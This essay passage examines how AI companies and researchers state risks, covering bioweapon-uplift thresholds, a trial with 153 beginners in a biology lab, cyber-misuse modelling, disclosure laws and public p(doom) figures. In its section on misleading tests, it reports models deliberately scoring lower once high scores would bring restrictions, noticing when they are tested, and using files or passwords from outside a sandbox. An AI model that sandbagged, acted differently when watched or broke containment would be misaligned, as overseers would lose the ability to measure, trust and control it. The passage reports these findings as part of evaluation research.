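Suppose the threshold is a doubling of beginners' success rate, and two companies run trials. One estimates that its model multiplies success by 1.1, with an interval from 0.3 to 4. The other estimates 1.9, with an interval from 1.6 to 2.3. Both can say that they cannot rule out a doubling, but the first knows almost nothing about its model's effect, while the second has good evidence that its model comes close to the threshold. A company that had run no trial could also say that it cannot rule out a doubling.

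The sentence therefore describes a decision about where to put the burden of proof. Filters may still be worthwhile even if the model probably falls short of the threshold, because a successful attack could kill a great many people, while filters only slow some researchers down. The official closed schools for a similar reason when the chance of a severe epidemic was only just above 1%.

Other companies were in much the same position in 2025 but described it differently. OpenAI classed two products as having "High capability" in this area and called this a precaution taken without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an "early warning alert". A reader comparing the three announcements could easily think that OpenAI had found the most danger and Google the least.

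### Anthropic's judgments in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns making existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns making new ones. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on an earlier model, describes CB-2 as the point where a well-resourced team could use AI to replace extremely specialised experts.

| Model | Threshold | Anthropic's judgment |
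|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Significant help for people with basic training | Could not rule it out |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1, existing weapons | Treats the model as having reached it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-2, new weapons | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | CB-2, new weapons | Not reached |

"Not reached" is a more informative judgment than "could not rule out", because readers can dispute it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to stand in for scarce experts.

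Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the main results from specialists' use of Mythos 5.2 on demanding research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the specialists' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original an idea was.

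The estimate of time saved had almost doubled since Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, while feasibility remained low. The increase in time saved is alarming if a shortage of expert time is what stops people from making a new weapon, but the low feasibility is reassuring if the obstacle is a shortage of good judgment. Both time estimates are also opinions about what people would have managed without the model, and can be badly wrong.

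Zvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but he doubted that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in advance. He also asked what higher number would have counted as crossing the threshold, which is the right question to ask of any "not reached" judgment. Without an answer, a company can accept each increase because it is small, and outsiders can't tell when it should have stopped. A strict cut-off is also flawed, because no single score captures the ability to make a weapon. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports that the company's February 2026 policy put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. This change makes it more important to publish what would change the assessment.

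Anthropic limits access to Mythos 5.2, the version with looser biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations can apply to use Mythos for biomedical research.

A little evidence also comes from real use. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases in which researchers sought help with potentially dangerous biology. In one, a user linked to a military research institute wanted a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Despite the headline, Anthropic stressed that intent was hard to judge, because vaccine research uses many of the same methods. The five cases include only requests that Anthropic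 noticed, so they can't show how common such requests are. But because these users were scientists, the cases suggest that a test on beginners would miss part of the risk.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025.

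The participants worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. "No significant difference" means only that this interval includes 1, the ratio for no effect. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are compatible with AI lowering it to under 2% or raising it to 17%.

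So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit, so "AI gave no help" would be a poor summary. In the AI group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

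Hong and colleagues conclude from the data that an effect above 2.6 times is unlikely. This is useful because some fears about AI involve much larger effects. But the limit applies to beginners with four hours of AI training, using mid-2025 models. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Later models are more capable, and later users may be better at getting help from them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

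The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. A person who passed every task in the trial would still be far from having a weapon. These omissions also mean that an AI model could be dangerous in ways the trial did not measure, such as by helping someone plan the whole project.

### Why tests can mislead in both directions

A test shows only what its testers got a model to do. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders added software to help some models plan and use tools, and thereby got better results on cyber tasks than pre-release tests had found. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of effort by the testers.

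Models can also detect that they are being tested. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model.

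One of Anthropic's most encouraging results could partly reflect its model recognising that it was being tested. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 had recognised half the scenarios and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the rest would have been about 6%, still far below 21%. Recognition would therefore explain little of the improvement unless the model recognised most of the scenarios.

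Other problems make AI look more dangerous than it is. A model may have seen the answers during training. Experts also usually write the questions, and a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. One study found that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' study had access to the same model, but very few completed the core tasks.

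A company can't remove all these errors, but it can publish enough for readers to judge their direction.

| Problem | Likely error | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Testers made little effort | Ability looks too low | Hours spent, tools used, and whether scores were still rising at the end |
| Safety training made the model refuse | Ability looks too low | Whether testers used a version without safeguards |
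| The model recognised the test | Ability may look too low, and behaviour too good | How often it mentioned a test, and the results without those cases |
| The model had seen the answers | Ability looks too high | Whether the questions were private |
| The test covered only some of the steps | Real-world risk looks too high | Which steps it left out, and how hard they are |

### Estimating misuse with a model of the attack

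An alternative is to estimate the harm itself, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to do for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They broke each kind into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. They first estimated these factors for a world with little or no use of AI, then estimated how each would change as AI scores rose on two benchmarks of hacking skill. Finally, they used a computer to draw values at random from the estimated ranges many times, producing a range for the total damage.

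Suppose 50 groups each attack ten times a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50%, the damage rises about fivefold, to $51 million a year. A company that tested only whether AI makes attacks more successful would have estimated $15 million a year.

The errors multiply as well. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the total could be about nine times too high or too low. The top of that range is about 81 times the bottom, which makes it even wider than the official's first range for the fatality rate.

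Much of the input was also opinion. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the nine scenarios, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The estimates were therefore least certain for the most capable AI systems, the ones people most want estimates for.

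Murray and colleagues used AI models in the role of experts to cover all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The AI models often predicted a smaller effect and gave narrower ranges than the human experts did, so the ranges for the scenarios that no group of people estimated may be too narrow.

In the models, the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible given how inaccurate the predictions for the trial of beginners were. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

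Even so, the method is better than an unexplained "low risk". A critic who thinks AI won't attract new attackers can change that one factor and see how much the total falls. A government can learn which factor to measure next. The results are most safely reported as comparisons, such as which type of attack AI helps most, with the range printed beside any damage figure.

### What companies have to publish

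Europe and California now have disclosure rules that cover assessments like these. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. They must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to what Zvi wanted from Anthropic, but the public may never see the report, because companies agree to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

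California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires more public disclosure. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment, its results and the role of any outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

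Neither set of rules requires a company to publish the number of people in a trial, the interval around the result or the score that would change its conclusion. A company could probably comply with a summary that said it "could not rule out" significant help for beginners. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of where a model succeeds could guide an attacker, but a sample size or an interval would not.

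Some companies already go further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned AI into separate claims, one of which is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Critics can then challenge a particular claim instead of the overall verdict. The UN panel would also require independent testing against common standards, as in medicine and aviation, because even a well-organised argument depends on data the company collected.

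### A capability claim rewritten

The original claim was short: "We could not rule out that the model could help beginners create biological weapons." Claude Opus 4 was among the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, so a better version could use their results. The threshold of a doubling is invented:

"We do not know whether the AI models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, significantly help beginners with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. We would call a doubling of their success rate significant. In an eight-week trial with a virus not known to cause disease, 4 of 77 beginners with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or made it 2.6 times as high. The trial did not cover obtaining materials or building a weapon, so we cannot use it to estimate the chance of an attack. We will keep our safeguards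 for now. We would consider relaxing them if a larger trial ruled out a doubling, and would strengthen them if it showed one. These results do not apply to newer models."

A newspaper could accurately shorten this to "Trial too small to show whether AI helps beginners make bioweapons". A larger trial would be expensive. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded without it, a trial would need about 900 participants to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and several new models would probably come out before the trial finished. Researchers could learn more from fewer people by measuring how far each person gets instead of only who finishes, if they choose the measure in advance.

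## Stating probabilities of AI catastrophe in public

Some of the people who build AI give a probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called their p(doom). Researchers can run a larger trial if one of 153 beginners is too small, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction, and there are no records of how often a new technology causes it.

### The 10% estimate of September 2026

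On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He later added that present models posed a low risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as worrying instead about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which might arise once AI systems start building better versions of themselves.

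Hubinger's post was clearer than most statements of this kind because he named the event and the period and said the opinion was his own. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, credited him for writing "kill all humans", because many people mean very different things by "existential risk". But "over 10%" fits both 11% and 90%. "Could" is also ambiguous, since a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone is a smaller danger than a 10% chance that it does so. Hubinger did not say in that post how he had arrived at the figure, or whether he expected governments to step in.

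The next day, the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about the estimate. He said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. These remarks are compatible because the 10% expresses direct uncertainty, about whether the catastrophe will happen, while "nobody really knows" expresses very low confidence in the evidence. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* included both, but its headline gave the 10% without the low confidence.

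Other editors kept different parts of Hubinger's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* did best, because the rest of its headline gave the ten-year period and attributed the figure to an Anthropic safety researcher. SFist, a San Francisco news site, kept the period and the speaker but dropped "more than" (Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). The Los Angeles Times' headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, named no speaker and gave no period, and a summary above the article moved the danger to "this decade". Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, so if the risk were spread evenly, more than half would come after 2030.

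Axios and Eastern Eye left the probability out of their headlines, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and *Why are companies unable to do anything*. Eastern Eye asked why companies could not act "despite knowing" that AI could kill everyone within the decade, presenting one researcher's guess as something the industry knew.

Hubinger had written in a separate post that the risk from present models was low, but none of these headlines mentioned this. The CBS News article, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, did not mention it in the text either. Financial Express included it and said that the 10% was a personal view, not an official Anthropic forecast.

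### How people reacted

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the shock to a difference in language. In an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Elsewhere, people compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a medicine, and almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, published a post whose title accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. Others suspected the estimate was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. In Britain, Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited the estimate in a letter calling for a new international treaty on AI, Gaydio reported.

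On 21 September, several members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, speaking for themselves and not the panel, asked for calmer language. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people treated AI risk as either the end of the world or nothing to worry about. Yoshua Bengio wanted speakers to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

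Bengio's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle what a researcher who privately thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% should say. Avoiding numbers also doesn't necessarily make language calmer. Bengio has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity". With one bullet in six chambers, that implies a chance of about 17%, but readers can't tell whether he meant to suggest that figure.

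### The case against giving a number

The best-known critics of p(doom) are the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in 2026, they consider three ways a forecaster might try to justify a particular figure to a sceptic.

A forecaster might estimate the risk from past cases, as a car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of cases a reference class. The insurer's estimate varies by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers it chooses, which is an acceptable error. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which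 are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

A good theory could make up for the lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though none ever has, because an asteroid is a purely physical system and they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and superintelligent machines would behave.

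That leaves personal judgment as the basis for these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a number makes such a judgment look like the product of a validated method, because nearly every other forecast policymakers see comes from one. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence and ignore the 80%.

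Narayanan and Kapoor confine their argument to public policy. They say a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, especially when some people bear most of the burden. A ban on releasing publicly downloadable AI models, for example, would hurt the companies and researchers who depend on those models, and "an expert feels it is about 10%" is a poor reason to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private companies using such estimates, or to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the survey whose forecasts of AI time horizons fell behind actual progress within weeks.

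They are right that nobody can defend 10% against 5% or 20%. But the same objection applies to anyone who says the risk is negligible. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's estimate with the words "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). Huang has also said there is virtually no chance of extinction from AI by 2030. He has no validated method for that either. (Hinton pointed out that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development. Anthropic had money at stake too, but neither company's interests tell us what the probability is.)

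Not knowing the probability is also a weak reason for doing nothing. Under Stephen Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning, it is part of the case for precaution, if the threat is realistic and people would give up little that they care about. A government could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the 10% estimate and still require safety tests. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be harder to justify, because people could lose a great deal.

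### The case for giving one

Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities for one-time events, which have no long-run frequency. One reason to state them is that people making decisions rely on a probability whether or not they state it.

Suppose a set of safety rules would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth and cost 0.1% of the value of everything that extinction would destroy. The rules are worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 1%. A minister who rejects them because nobody knows the probability is acting as though it were below 1%. Writing that estimate down would let other people ask the minister to justify it.

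The rules are worthwhile whether the probability of catastrophe is 5% or 20%, so it doesn't matter that nobody can tell these apart. Stating the numbers exposes a more important disagreement but doesn't settle it. Hubinger's figure is above the threshold at which the rules become worthwhile, while Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

Stating the probability of AI catastrophe in words instead of numbers would hide how large it is. On the US intelligence agencies' scale, a 10% chance is "very unlikely". An analyst could correctly describe a one-in-ten chance of human extinction that way, and most readers would stop worrying. "A serious possibility" would be no better. Sherman Kent found in 1951 that his own colleagues took that phrase to mean very different odds.

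These are good arguments for stating a probability among people who know it is only an opinion, but in public, many listeners don't know that. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) points out that the probabilities most people meet come from rain forecasts, polls and the success rates of operations. When an AI researcher says 20%, listeners reasonably assume that the researcher worked it out in a similar way. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of losing everything at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure.

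Valentine has no experiment to show that listeners think this way, but speakers and listeners clearly attach different meanings to these numbers. Hinton told the Guardian that he was not predicting a particular event and used a number to convey that the danger was serious, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika. He compared the danger to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. He could have made the same point with 5% or 20%, but an economist who used one of those numbers in a calculation instead of 10% would get an answer half or twice as large.

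Valentine lists four ways for a researcher to avoid the problem, none of them fully satisfactory:

| What the researcher could do | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Give the number after explaining that there are no good models and that researchers disagree | People who quote it usually drop the explanation |
| Say "a small but serious chance" | The estimate is lost |
| Quote the median from a survey of researchers | It isn't the speaker's own view |
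| Decline to give a number, but call the risk far too high | Listeners learn hardly anything |

The drawback of quoting a survey hardly matters for a government agency, because the public wants to know experts' views rather than a press officer's. The agency does need a survey with a clearly worded question.

### What surveys of experts add

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks. It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates with their reasons, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Each expert rated the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, by dividing 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

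If companies and governments took no new measures, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The estimate for AI that pursues the wrong goals fell from about 17% to 9%.

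"Catastrophic" meant something much milder here than in Hubinger's estimate, although these figures look even more alarming. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, as a severe hurricane can, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced forecasts for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%. The difference in definition must explain much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, because different people took part.

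The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be found by adding up the 18 risks of at least 10%, because the total would be at least 180%. With exactly a 10% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always happened together. The true figure depends on how much the risks overlap, and they clearly do, since an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the 18 figures do not imply that it is high.

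They also say that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not tested frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. Few of these warnings reached the public in September. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article about extinction, included a chart of the Delphi figures with 21.5% at the top. It did not mention that $100 billion in losses would count, so a reader could easily have taken 21.5% as the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030.

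Surveys that ask about extinction itself also have problems. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 5%, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). When the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. If both questions concerned the same outcome, the second answer should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Perhaps describing a particular route made the danger easier to imagine. Changing the form of the answer can matter far more, as in the survey where the median was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

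Listing the published figures side by side shows that people often disagree about a number while talking about different events.

| Who | Probability | Event | Period, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
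| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None |
| Jensen Huang | Virtually zero | AI causes human extinction | By 2030 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 survey | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe | None |
| Forecasters in the 2022 tournament | About 3% | AI causes human extinction | This century |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | 21.5% | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, from dangerous capabilities | By late 2030 |

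Huang and Hinton may disagree less than they seem to, because an extinction in 2045 would be consistent with both of their statements. The gap between the tournament forecasters' 3% and Hubinger's 10% is wider than it looks, because the 3% covers more than 70 years and the 10% covers only ten years.

### Whether good forecasters are more or less worried

One way to choose between these figures would be to trust the people with the best forecasting record. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about events a few years away and about extinction by 2100. This was partly so that it could later check whether those who were more accurate about the near-term events were more or less worried about extinction.

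The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the first 38 questions to come due. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, then, neither sceptics nor worried researchers can claim that better forecasters tend to agree with them.

This is weak evidence, since many of the 38 questions had little to do with AI, and someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen without having any insight into superintelligence. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. For now, the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about validation, because we still can't use forecasters' accuracy on past questions, the most obvious test, to decide whose p(doom) to believe.

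### How a survey answer became a different claim

Even a carefully planned survey can go wrong between the question and the report. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Its first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

The panel had forecast the share of panellists who would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, not the probability that progress would be rapid. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so on average she expects a share of 24%. A second expert sees only a 5% chance of rapid progress, but expects the whole panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. He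 also expects a share of 24%, although her probability of rapid progress is four times his.

Bouchard, who had also criticised the institute's extinction survey, was the first to notice the problem. The institute's researchers defended the question by arguing that the forecast can be scored, since anyone will be able to count the panellists' answers in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also trusted the panel's collective judgment more than any single member's, and said the report's main findings did not depend on this question.

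These are fair reasons for asking the question, but not for reporting the answer as a probability of rapid progress. The institute accepted this and corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The institute also agreed to make clear that "rapid" only had to be the best match of the three, since someone could choose it without expecting everything in its description to happen.

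The correction can't show what respondents had in mind. At least one admitted answering the simpler question, and others probably did too. A better survey would ask respondents for both the probability of rapid progress, which readers want to know, and the share of panellists who will choose rapid progress, which researchers can score.

### "Over 10%" rewritten

A statement of p(doom) should specify the event, the date and what the speaker assumes about policy, because the policy assumption can change the figure severalfold. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 20% if companies carry on as they are and at 4% if governments slow them down, and thinks both are equally likely. The researcher could honestly report 20%, 4% or the average, 12%. If governments then acted on the warning and humanity survived, that would not show the 20% was wrong, because it applied only if companies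 carried on as they were. Similarly, Liberia's 8,012 Ebola cases did not show how many there would have been without a response.

The speaker should also say what would change the estimate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some idea of what that could be. They used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. About 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions, mainly because of differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

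Podcast guests are not typical experts, and they may have other reasons they don't mention on air. But new evidence could bear on both these questions, so it is reasonable to ask a researcher which findings would change their estimate.

A fuller version of Hubinger's estimate could read as follows. The 15%, the policy assumption and the conditions for changing the estimate are invented.

"My guess is that there is about a 15% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. The risk from present models is low, but I worry about far more capable systems that AI may soon help to build. My guess assumes that governments do not slow development. It is a judgment from my work on AI safety, and no tested method supports it. Other experts' guesses range from almost zero to near certainty. I would lower my guess below 5% if researchers found a way to check that a system more capable than people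 was safe, and raise it above 30% if companies let AI design its successors without being able to check the work."

Readers who disagree can now say which part they reject. They still can't score the forecast if the world survives until 2036, because someone who said 15% also thought it probably would. The researcher could add forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as the chance that an AI company will hand over most of its research to AI by the end of 2027. Given the tournament's results, a good score on these would not prove the 15% right, but readers would see whether events were moving towards the danger the researcher described.

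The statement also contains no advice, though according to Nolan, Coxon did urge researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions. People in L'Aquila could protect themselves by sleeping outside, but a member of the public can do very little about superintelligence, so most of the advice would be for governments. The advice is best kept in a separate sentence from the estimate, because someone may accept the 15% and still think a proposed treaty is a bad idea.

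Few newspapers would print the whole paragraph, so the researcher also needs a sentence that can travel alone:

"My guess is a 15% chance that future AI kills everyone by 2036, unless governments slow it down."

The headlines from September suggest which words an editor might cut.

| Cut | Resulting headline | What readers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | "Researcher guesses 15% chance future AI kills everyone by 2036" | That the figure assumes no slowdown |
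| The speaker, the period and the condition, as in the Los Angeles Times | "Is there really a 15% chance future AI kills everyone?" | Also that it is one person's guess, and the date |
| The probability, as in Eastern Eye | "Future AI kills everyone by 2036 unless governments slow it down" | That the researcher thinks it probably won't happen |

The first headline is still fair. The word "guess" replaces a longer explanation about missing models, and "future" keeps the point about present systems that Hubinger had made in a separate post. The second is vague but not false. The third is much worse than anything printed in September, because Hubinger's "could" had still marked the claim as uncertain when editors removed the number. A researcher worried about such a headline can write "could kill" and accept some ambiguity about what the 15% measures.

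Including the disagreement among experts would make any version of the sentence too long, but a journalist can describe it in the next line: "Other experts' guesses range from almost zero to near certainty."
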